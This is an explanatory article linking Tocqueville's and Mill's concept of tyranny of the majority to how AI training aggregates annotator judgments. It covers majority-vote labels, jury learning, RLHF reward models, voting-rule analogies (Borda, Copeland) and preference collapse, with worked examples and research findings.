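# Tyranny of the majority and majority-vote aggregation of human feedback for AI

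## The warning about majorities and how AI training combines human judgments

Tyranny of the majority is the oppression of a minority by a majority with unchecked power to decide. The idea comes from democratic theory. John Adams, later the second US president, used the phrase in 1788, and Alexis de Tocqueville in France and John Stuart Mill in England gave it most of its present meaning in the nineteenth century.

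AI researchers have since borrowed the warning about the tyranny of the majority. Developers train many AI systems on the judgments of annotators, people paid or recruited to label data or compare AI outputs. Annotators often disagree, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one result. If the rule favours the majority view, the finished system may carry that view to everyone who uses it, including people who would have answered differently. Whether this counts as tyranny depends on what Tocqueville and Mill feared and on what happens to dissenting judgments during training.

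### Tocqueville on unlimited power

In *Democracy in America* (1835), Tocqueville held that all authority comes from the will of the majority, but he also thought it detestable to say that a people may do whatever it likes. He resolved this apparent contradiction by appealing to justice, which he described as a law made by the majority of mankind. He compared a nation to a jury applying that law, and argued that a jury should not have more power than the society whose law it applies. Someone who refuses to obey an unjust law can therefore accept the majority's right to command and still appeal to the higher authority of humanity at large.

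The main argument against giving a majority unlimited power treats the majority as one individual, whose opinions and usually interests are opposed to those of another individual, the minority. Everyone agrees that a person with absolute power may use it to wrong his adversaries. People do not change their characters by joining together, and they do not become more patient with obstacles as they grow stronger. So anyone who would refuse unlimited power to one person has no good reason to grant it to many.

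A defender of majorities can answer that greater numbers improve judgment, even if they don't change character. Tocqueville knew this argument, and traced the majority's moral authority partly to the belief that many people together are wiser than one, and partly to the principle that the interests of the many come before those of the few. He also saw that American parties accepted the majority's rights because each hoped to use those rights itself one day. A group has no such hope if it can join the majority only by giving up the thing in dispute. Tocqueville's example was an aristocracy, but the point applies to any group that can expect to lose every time.

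Tocqueville was alarmed that a wronged person in the United States had nowhere to turn. The legislature represented the majority, the executive served it, the troops were the majority under arms, and in some states voters even elected the judges. In a footnote to the section headed *Tyranny of the Majority*, he describes what happened in Baltimore during the War of 1812, when a newspaper opposed the war, which was popular there. A mob broke the presses and attacked the editors' house. The militia ignored the call to turn out, so the magistrates put the editors in prison to save their lives. The mob came back at night, forced its way into the prison, killed one editor and left the others for dead. A jury acquitted the accused. Tocqueville's complaint was that there was no sure barrier against such things, though he did not say they happened often, and that American manners did more than American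 law to prevent them.

Tocqueville's remedies leave the majority in charge but slow it down. He wanted a legislature that represents the majority without being a slave to its passions, an executive with some authority of its own, and a judiciary independent of both. In the following chapter he described checks that already existed. The majority could issue a decree but had to rely on townships and counties, which he compared to breakwaters, to carry it out. Lawyers had a professional taste for order and precedent, and judges could declare a law unconstitutional.

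Tocqueville treats the jury as both an instrument of the majority and a check on it. In chapter 7, the jury is the majority with the right to judge cases, and Baltimore shows the danger of that. In chapter 8, he still calls it an instrument of the majority's supremacy, as direct a consequence of popular sovereignty as universal suffrage, but he adds that jury service changes the people who serve. They learn to judge a neighbour as they would wish to be judged, and in civil cases they also hear a judge sum up the arguments and explain the law. The jury thus checks the majority by educating it. Tocqueville was certain that juries benefit the jurors, though he admitted that he did not know whether they benefit the litigants.

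Tocqueville also feared the majority's power over opinion. He argued that a king controls only what people do, while a majority also influences what they want to do. In America, discussion stopped once the majority had made up its mind. An author who went too far lost his career, though not his life. People who privately agreed with him kept quiet and kept their distance, and eventually he fell silent too. The Inquisition had never managed to stop irreligious books from circulating in Spain, but Tocqueville thought the majority in the United States removed even the wish to publish them.

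### Mill on opinion and on representation

*On Liberty* (1859), by Mill, is mainly about this kind of pressure. Mill first objected to the phrase "self-government". He argued that the people who exercise power are not always the people they exercise it over, so the phrase describes the government "of each by all the rest". In practice, the people's will means the will of the most numerous or most active part of the people, or of those who manage to pass for the majority.

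Such a group can enforce its preferences through social disapproval as well as law. Mill thought disapproval more formidable than many kinds of political oppression because, although its penalties are milder, it reaches further into the details of life and leaves fewer ways to escape. Custom makes this hard to notice since, as Mill observed, the rules of any age and country look self-evident to the people who live under them. Most people treat their own liking as reason enough for a rule, and if the reason they give only appeals to a similar liking in others, it is still "only many people's liking instead of one".

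Mill's remedy was to let a majority coerce someone, whether by law or by public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. He was even stricter about opinions, holding that all of mankind would have no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence mankind. He argued that silencing the dissenter harms everyone else. The dissenter may be right, and anyone who rules that out assumes their own infallibility. A mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and the prevailing opinion rarely contains all of it. Even a wholly true opinion becomes a prejudice when nobody contests it, and in time people recite it without understanding what it means.

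Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill turned to the counting of votes. He argued that people who speak of democracy commonly confuse government by the whole people, equally represented, with government by a mere majority that has all the representatives. He accepted that the minority must lose when a parliament votes, but not that it should therefore have no members in the parliament.

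Shutting out the minority does not reliably give power to the majority either. If every member wins a seat with 51 per cent of the vote, and 51 per cent of the members then pass a law, those members were chosen by only about 26 per cent of voters. Mill called this rule by a majority of the majority, and it can arise wherever one winner-takes-all count uses the results of another.

Mill favoured a scheme by Thomas Hare, an English electoral reformer. Any candidate who collects a quota of votes, from anywhere in the country, wins a seat. The quota is the number of voters divided by the number of seats, so a million voters and 500 seats give a quota of 2,000. Voters rank the candidates, and if a voter's first choice has too few votes to win or already has a quota, the vote passes to the next name instead of being wasted. Mill wrote in the same chapter, *Of True and False Democracy*, that, among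 other gains, every minority large enough to fill a quota would have a member, and no voter would have a representative he had not chosen.

### Two harms, and Dahl's reply

These arguments describe two different harms. One is being outvoted, when a group loses one decision, or every decision, and has to live with the result. The other is pressure to conform, when people stop voicing a view, or stop forming it, because the opinion around them is so uniform. Either can occur without the other, since a minority can keep arguing after losing a vote, and a dissenter can fall silent where nobody has held one. Independent courts and proportional representation address outvoting, while Mill's defence of open dispute addresses conformity.

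Some democratic theorists think the alarm about outvoting rests on a confusion, because democracy itself limits what a majority may do. In *Democracy and Its Critics*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1989) presents the argument as a dialogue between an advocate of democracy and a critic who worries that a majority will infringe a minority's rights. The advocate notes that this worry is sometimes presented as a paradox: if a majority may not take away a minority's rights, it loses rights of its own, and if it may, the minority loses them, so no solution can be both democratic and just. The advocate calls the dilemma spurious. A majority may well have the strength to strip a minority of its political rights, but it cannot have the right to, because the democratic process needs those rights. A majority that removes them is in effect declaring that the group should not govern itself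 democratically.

Dahl's argument seems logically correct, but the critic replies that majorities are not always logical. Tocqueville found an example when he asked a Pennsylvanian why he had seen no Black voters at the polls. The man replied that the law gave them the vote but they were afraid of ill-treatment, and that the magistrates could not protect them against the majority's prejudice. By Dahl's argument that majority was wrong, but the argument gives the magistrates no means to resist it. It also protects only the rights on which the process depends, so it offers little to a minority that keeps its vote and always loses, or to a person whose neighbours shun him.

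### From several annotators to one label

In AI training, the simplest counterpart of an election is the labeling of a dataset for a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A developer pays several annotators to label each item, for instance to mark an online comment as toxic or not. The developer then gives the item the label that the most annotators chose, called the majority-vote label. The developer treats this label as the "ground truth", or correct answer, and trains the model to reproduce it.

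If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, a majority vote labels it "toxic", just as it would if all five had agreed. The model is trained on that label, with no record of the two dissenting judgments. The same can happen with openly moral questions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examines Delphi, a model that outputs moral judgments about everyday situations. Delphi's developers asked three crowd workers whether each machine-written judgment was plausible and took the majority answer as the correct label, so two people could decide it.

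Keeping every annotator's label separate does not by itself stop the majority from overriding the minority. Gordon and colleagues point out that a training algorithm reduces its total error by predicting well for the largest group of annotators. If 60 per cent of annotators call a certain kind of comment toxic, a well-trained model will give such comments a toxicity score of about 0.6. That score still reflects the disagreement, but a platform that removes everything above 0.5 disregards the judgment of the other 40 per cent.

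### From comparisons to a tuned model

Chatbots write open-ended text, so a fixed set of labels does not suit them. The best-known method for training them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer when comparing them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of RLHF.

First, the developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks annotators which is better, typically with so little instruction that they can easily disagree. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One annotator may care most about accuracy, another about sending the user to a doctor, and a third about sparing the user anxiety. Each may pick a different reply without making a mistake.

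Next, the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives each response a single score. Scores and comparisons are different kinds of thing, and the usual link between them is the Bradley–Terry model. In words: the gap between two scores sets the chance that an annotator prefers one response to the other. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_0$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_0)$,

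$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If seven annotators in ten prefer $y_1$, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points. The scores therefore reflect the size of the majority, unlike a majority-vote label, but not the identity of the annotators, since $r$ depends only on the prompt and the response.

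In the last step the developer tunes the chatbot to write responses that score highly, while keeping it close to a reference model, usually the version from before this step. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the first term is the average score of the chatbot's responses. The second is a penalty that grows as the tuned model $\pi$ drifts from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. The annotators' comparisons affect this step only through the scores.

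Developers also use AI models as cheaper annotators. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses, a model compares responses against a written list of principles, and people contribute their judgment mainly by choosing those principles.

### How the phrase entered AI research

Under the heading "The Tyranny of the Mean", Talat and colleagues objected in 2021 that averaging suits questions with one checkable answer, such as the weight of an ox, but that an average of moral judgments often just reflects the majority or the status quo. Gordon and colleagues extended the comparison with government in 2022 by proposing jury learning, which predicts each annotator's judgment and lets the system's operator choose which kinds of annotators decide. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton studied a plan to average people's preferences about how self-driving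 cars should crash, and found that a minority would get its way in less than its proportional share of disputes. In 2025, Buyl and colleagues used "tyranny of the majority" in passing, while reviewing earlier work, to describe the risk that a single ground-truth label privileges some views at the expense of others.

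## Majority-vote labels and jury learning

Developers have a good reason to take majority votes, which is that voting removes mistakes. Suppose a question has a right answer, each annotator finds it with probability $p$, and annotators make their mistakes independently. If an odd number $n$ of them vote, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

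which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right. With $p = 0.7$, one annotator is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three 78 per cent and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided $p$ is above one half. On a question like this, a vote oppresses nobody. An annotator who clicked the wrong button has no interest in seeing the mistake survive.

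These assumptions can fail. If each annotator is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among eleven is right only about 25 per cent of the time. This could happen with a slur that a community has reclaimed, if most annotators don't know the reclaimed meaning. Annotators who share a blind spot will also make the same mistakes, so hiring more of them helps little. Some questions have no right answer, and for those $p$ is meaningless.

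### What annotators are for

Whether a majority label is appropriate depends on what the developer wants from annotators, which RLHF papers rarely state. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and holding authority.

In the first role, annotators decide cases as the designers would if they had the time. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When screening prospective annotators, they counted it against anyone who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. In this role, a dissenting label is an error, and a majority label is usually good enough. A minority may well object to the designers' preferences, but any wrong done to it comes from those preferences and not from the vote.

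Annotators can also give evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Condorcet's reasoning then applies, and a majority label is defensible. If their evidence is about a community's standards, such as whether a word is offensive, Coyne argues that the developer should record the percentage of annotators who gave each answer, because the developer is trying to measure the spread of opinion.

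When annotators have authority, their judgments count because of who they are, regardless of what they know. Coyne thinks a group of annotators can have this authority if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Such a "mini-legislature" might decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Majority rule is a reasonable default for these decisions, particularly when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. A group that the other annotators outvote on every item concerning it has no such chance, and neither did the aristocrats Tocqueville described.

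Coyne attributes some of the neglect of minorities to developers who confuse these roles. A developer may want to know what the public thinks but remove outliers from the pool, as if the only aim were to copy the designers. Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI told its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own convictions or their community's standards. If annotators interpret the instructions differently, they are answering different questions, and a vote among them doesn't settle any of those questions.

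### Treating dissent as noise

Some engineers build the assumption that dissent is error into the training method. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They assume that a dataset mixes clean comparisons with flipped ones, in which the annotator chose the worse response:

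$$p_{\text{data}} = (1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,p_{\text{flipped}}, \qquad 0 \le \epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Their method reduces the influence of comparisons to which the model being trained assigns a very low probability, and the least probable ones have almost no effect. It also estimates $\epsilon$ and identifies the comparisons most likely to be flips. When the researchers deliberately flipped up to 40 per cent of the labels, the method outperformed its rivals. They then applied it to a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic and estimated that about 25 per cent were flips. Removing the suspect comparisons improved the results of all the training methods they compared, with GPT-4 as the judge.

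The researchers knew the right answers only for the labels they had flipped themselves, not for the Anthropic data. In many of the suspect Anthropic comparisons, both responses complied with a harmful request, and an annotator who picks the less popular of two bad answers hasn't obviously made a mistake. A method like this can't distinguish a consistent minority from a collection of errors.

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they write that they treat the majority opinion as the true target and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, because most people tend to share a standard for those tasks, but inappropriate and potentially harmful for opinion formation or deliberative dialogue. They are surely right about opinion formation and deliberative dialogue. Toxicity is an odder example of a task with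 a shared standard, since much of the evidence that annotators disagree for good reasons comes from labeling toxicity and hate speech.

### Who disagrees, and about what

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowdworkers marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that crowdworkers disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. They also disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of those (42.6 per cent), they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". On the rest, at least one person chose "normal".

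Carelessness is a poor explanation for the splits between "hate speech" and "offensive". Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, and 58 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels shared at least half of their highlighted words. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These pairs seem to have noticed the same things but judged them differently. Muhumuza and colleagues can't tell whether those differences are cultural or personal, because HateXplain contains no information about the annotators' backgrounds. With only three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could also be one person's mistake.

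Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), argue that disagreement about hate speech often reflects differences between populations, such as demographic groups or political parties. They model individual annotators to find out when the group a statement targets disagrees with the majority about whether it is harmful. They allow that the majority may be mistaken or that opinion may be truly divided. A developer could correct a mistaken majority by finding annotators who understand the context better, but more knowledge won't resolve a true division of opinion.

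Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. Political leaning and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, but Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 per cent higher than White participants'. Which groups disagreed therefore depended on what they were rating. People also disagreed a great deal within each group. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

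### What models learn from disputed labels

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on HateXplain. One learned from majority labels and another from the proportions of votes. The third predicted each of 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged the predictions, a design that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran had proposed in 2022 to preserve minority perspectives. All three were right on 80 to 83 per cent of the posts on which annotators agreed and 55 to 58 per cent of those on which they disagreed, where the third classifier was the least accurate.

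Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to change the annotation itself. They suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graduated scale. They also suggest recruiting annotators from the communities being attacked, and paying and supporting them properly because the work can harm them.

Those accuracy figures are weak support for the conclusion. Accuracy requires one right answer per post, and when annotators split two to one, the majority's label counts as right. A low score therefore shows that the majority's label is hard to predict, not how badly the classifier treats the minority. The confidence figures are better evidence. When the majority-label classifier was wrong about a post on the line between hate and offence, its average confidence was 71 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the classifier with separate predictions. A platform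 that sends only low-confidence posts to human moderators would therefore catch fewer of these errors if it trained on majority labels.

Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect chatbots. They built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings and tuned seven open models on each with DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the responses' toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untuned models.

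| How the developer handles disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only the items on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Some of that difference may come from having more data, since each item had about three ratings. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it leaves one label per item, as voting does. This suggests that ignoring how far the outvoted raters were from the others does more damage than merging the ratings. Majority voting also did little better than using a single rater, which is surprising if voting is meant to remove noise.

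Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer, but their experiment measures toxicity by a single definition. It doesn't measure whether the outvoted raters would prefer the resulting chatbot, so it can't show that keeping their ratings benefits them.

### How jury learning works

Jury learning keeps every annotator's labels, and the operator chooses whose judgment should count. Gordon and colleagues demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, and the annotators also gave their gender, race, political affiliation, age and other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the annotators disagreed with each other 36 per cent of the time.

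The first step is to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts a subscriber's ratings. The model combines the text of the comment, the groups the annotator belongs to, and what it has learned about that annotator. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the model also uses ratings from similar people.

The operator then describes who should fill each seat on the jury, which typically has twelve. One seat might go to a conservative and another to a Black woman. The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment, so a comment about women's issues could get a jury with more women.

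Next, the system draws annotators at random to fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict:

$$V(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{b=1,\dots,100}\; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} \hat r(x, a_{b,j}),$$

where $\hat r(x, a_{b,j})$ is the predicted rating of comment $x$ by the annotator in seat $j$ of jury $b$. The median stops a few unusual juries from swaying the result. If the labels are categories instead of ratings, each jury takes a majority vote.

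The operator can also see how often the juries disagreed with one another and the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. That change can be as small as one seat. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 1.4 and members of another 0.7. With six seats each, the average is 1.05 and the comment counts as toxic. Moving one seat from the first group to the second lowers the average to 0.99, so the comment stays up.

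### What the tests found

Gordon and colleagues first checked their predictions against real ratings of comments the model had not seen. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. For Black annotators the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, the largest improvement for any racial group they reported. The standard classifier had been much less accurate for Black annotators than for the others, and jury learning nearly closed that gap.

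They also tested a version that was given an annotator's groups but not their identity, and its error was 0.81. Adding the groups reduced the error by 0.09, and adding the identity reduced it by another 0.20. Much of the dissent, then, doesn't follow the groups that researchers record. The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected also show disagreement among women and among men. Both results complicate the picture of a majority bloc outvoting a minority bloc. Dissent within groups is also a difficulty for jury learning, because its operator will usually fill seats by group.

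Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, as likely users, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The original dataset's annotator pool was 74 per cent White, and the moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share of that pool. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions tended to involve more divisive comments, with pairs of annotators disagreeing 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest.

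The comparison changed the model and the jurors at the same time, so some of the reversals may be due to the new model rather than the new jurors. The study also did not test whether a community's members would prefer the new decisions.

### Whether the jury protects a minority

Each jury still decides by majority vote, so a group with two of the twelve seats loses whenever the other ten jurors vote against it. Gordon and colleagues describe their method as a way to control how majorities form, and don't claim that it prevents this.

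Averaging gives a small group more influence, but it helps some minorities more than others. For example, jurors might rate comments from 0 (harmless) to 4, with comments removed if they average above 1. If two jurors rate a comment 4 and ten rate it 0.5, the average is 1.08 and the comment is removed. If two jurors rate a comment 0 and ten rate it 1.3, the average is again 1.08, and the two can't save the comment because they can't rate it below 0. At this threshold, averaging does more for a minority that wants abuse taken down than for one whose slang others mistake for abuse.

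The operator also gains much power. Gordon and colleagues admit that an operator could leave out a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist model. Coyne counts jury learning as giving annotators authority, because it is about whose voices should count. But the operator can pick the jury by hand and change it at will, so the jury need not be representative and doesn't bind the operator to anything. It can therefore fail both of Coyne's conditions for authority. Tocqueville argued against unlimited power in anyone's hands, so his argument applies to an operator as much as to a majority.

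Gordon and colleagues reply that somebody has to choose whose views a classifier follows, and that developers already do so without noticing when they train on whatever dataset is available. To make the choice openly, they propose that operators disclose their juries and let the public try out alternatives. They compare the resulting debate to the procedure by which parties in US courts can contest the removal of a juror. This is a good argument for jury learning over an unexamined majority vote, but an operator can use the method without disclosing anything. Gordon and colleagues also warn that platforms might use a jury to evade blame, and insist that the company remains responsible.

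No real person deliberates in jury learning, so the word "jury" overstates what the method does. Tocqueville valued juries largely for what they taught the jurors, but annotators learn nothing when a computer predicts their votes. Gordon and colleagues say they took only two things from real juries, a group that votes and a process for selecting it.

The predictions are also off by an average of 0.61 points, which is large when the threshold is 1. Averaging over a jury lowered the error to 0.27 in a test on 550 groups of ten annotators, but errors shared by most of the jurors won't cancel out. The smallest groups may have too few annotators to fill a seat. The system then blocks the seat and prompts the operator to collect more data, which may mean asking people for private details such as their sexual orientation.

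Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning only on toxicity. Four years later, Muhumuza and colleagues called jury learning the natural next test for disputed hate-speech labels, but they couldn't run it on HateXplain because they didn't have the annotators' backgrounds. A developer who kept only the majority labels can't use jury learning either.

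## Whether a single reward model lets the majority rule

A developer can train a reward model on every comparison, including those that a majority vote would discard. But the model still gives each response a single score, and fitting one set of scores to conflicting comparisons works like an election. The voting rule depends on how the developer prepares the data.

### Borda or Copeland

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what voting theory has revealed about RLHF. They start from a theorem about the Bradley–Terry model, which turns gaps between scores into predicted choices. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score, training ranks the responses by the Borda rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative:

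$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the average runs over the responses that the developer compares.

The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

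The right side is the Borda score. With the other scores fixed, the left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

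Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses, then train only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C.

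| Response | Majority contests won (Copeland) | Average share of annotators won (Borda) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 |

The Copeland rule picks A, while the Borda count picks B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, although 60 per cent prefer A.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example of the same pattern in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with five people and three colours. They find it counterintuitive that red wins when three of the five like blue best. Such a result looks more reasonable from the minority's side. In the example above, 40 per cent of annotators rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. The Borda rule tends to pick responses that most people can accept and to mark down polarising ones, which may also make chatbots bland.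 According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the arithmetic of training, and not only because of deliberate safety tuning.

So a reward model trained on raw comparisons can overrule a majority, and in this example it does so in the minority's favour.

### How easily the compromise fails

B wins, and the minority is protected, only because C is an option. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by 60 to 40 under both rules.

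Duplicate responses can also change which answer wins. If the developer includes four near-identical versions of A, and annotators split evenly between them, each version averages 0.54 and B averages only 0.52, so A wins even though no annotator has changed their mind. This could easily happen by accident, because developers usually get their candidate responses from a chatbot, and chatbots often write the same answer in several wordings.

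Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 per cent claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins. The minority can retaliate by claiming to like C best, which makes C the winner and leaves the majority with its last choice. But a coordinated majority can guarantee that A wins by having half its members rank B second and half rank C second. A then averages 0.6, and neither rival can get above 0.55 whatever the minority reports. Paid annotators who see isolated pairs have little reason to try this, but users who organise to influence a public chatbot's ratings might try it.

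The theorem also describes an ideal case. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that elections and RLHF differ in ways that affect how results from voting theory apply. One difference is that a real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simple model of this kind, a response can score lower than one that every annotator likes less. That outcome goes against everyone's preference, so it's hard to call it tyranny of the majority. However, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite earlier work showing that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single annotator labels each comparison.

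Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator's own preferences are consistent. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To match these choices, a reward model would have to score the first response about 0.69 points above the second, the second the same amount above the third, and the third the same amount above the first, which is impossible. The best it can do is score all three equally. Whichever response the chatbot gives, two-thirds of annotators would have preferred a particular alternative.

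### How later training enlarges a lead

The reward model's scores still reflect the size of a majority, but the next stage of training can exaggerate it. If tuning works perfectly, the chatbot's odds of writing $y_1$ rather than $y_0$ are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_0 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$, according to the reward model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The exponent $1/\beta$ is the tilt strength, which measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

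Suppose the reference model writes both responses equally often and 60 per cent of annotators prefer $y_1$. At a tilt strength of 1, the chatbot also gives $y_1$ 60 per cent of the time. This rises to about 88 per cent at a strength of 5 and about 98 per cent at 10. At 10, a user who shares the minority's view would almost never see the response they prefer, although 40 per cent of annotators preferred it too.

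Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". With no penalty, a 51 per cent majority is enough to make the chatbot give the majority's response every time. But their main concern is the reference model, which can distort the result even if the reward model is perfect. If the reference model writes $y_1$ nine times in ten, then at a tilt strength of 1 the tuned chatbot still writes $y_1$ about 86 per cent of the time, even though 60 per cent of annotators prefer $y_0$.

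Such lopsided reference models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model very often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is part of the reason, since longer texts are less probable. That weakens the link to minority opinion, because a long and a short response may express the same view. Xiao and colleagues also designed a different penalty, which encourages variety so that the chatbot's split between responses matches the reward model's. It reduced the mismatch by 29 per cent on one model and 41 per cent on the other.

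### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose advice they need to pay for college.

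Suppose 80 per cent of users gain one point each when the chatbot drops the grant and 20 per cent lose ten each. The average user loses 1.2 points. If the 20 per cent lose only one point each, the average user gains 0.6. The comparisons split 80 to 20 in both cases, so an aggregation rule that uses only those percentages can't distinguish a change that hurts users on average from one that helps them.

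People make more random slips when they barely care, so slips reveal a little about how strongly they feel. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a five-point preference chooses the better response more than 99 per cent of the time, so doubling the strength of the preference barely changes their choices. Halpern and colleagues prove that unless choice probabilities rise linearly with strength of preference, two populations can produce the same percentages while differing in which response would do more good overall. An even split, for instance, could mean that nobody cares or that two opposing camps feel strongly.

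Developers could collect more information. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell indifference from polarisation, and the time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which records intensity directly. They acknowledge that such ratings are harder to compare between people, since one person's 80 may be another person's 60.

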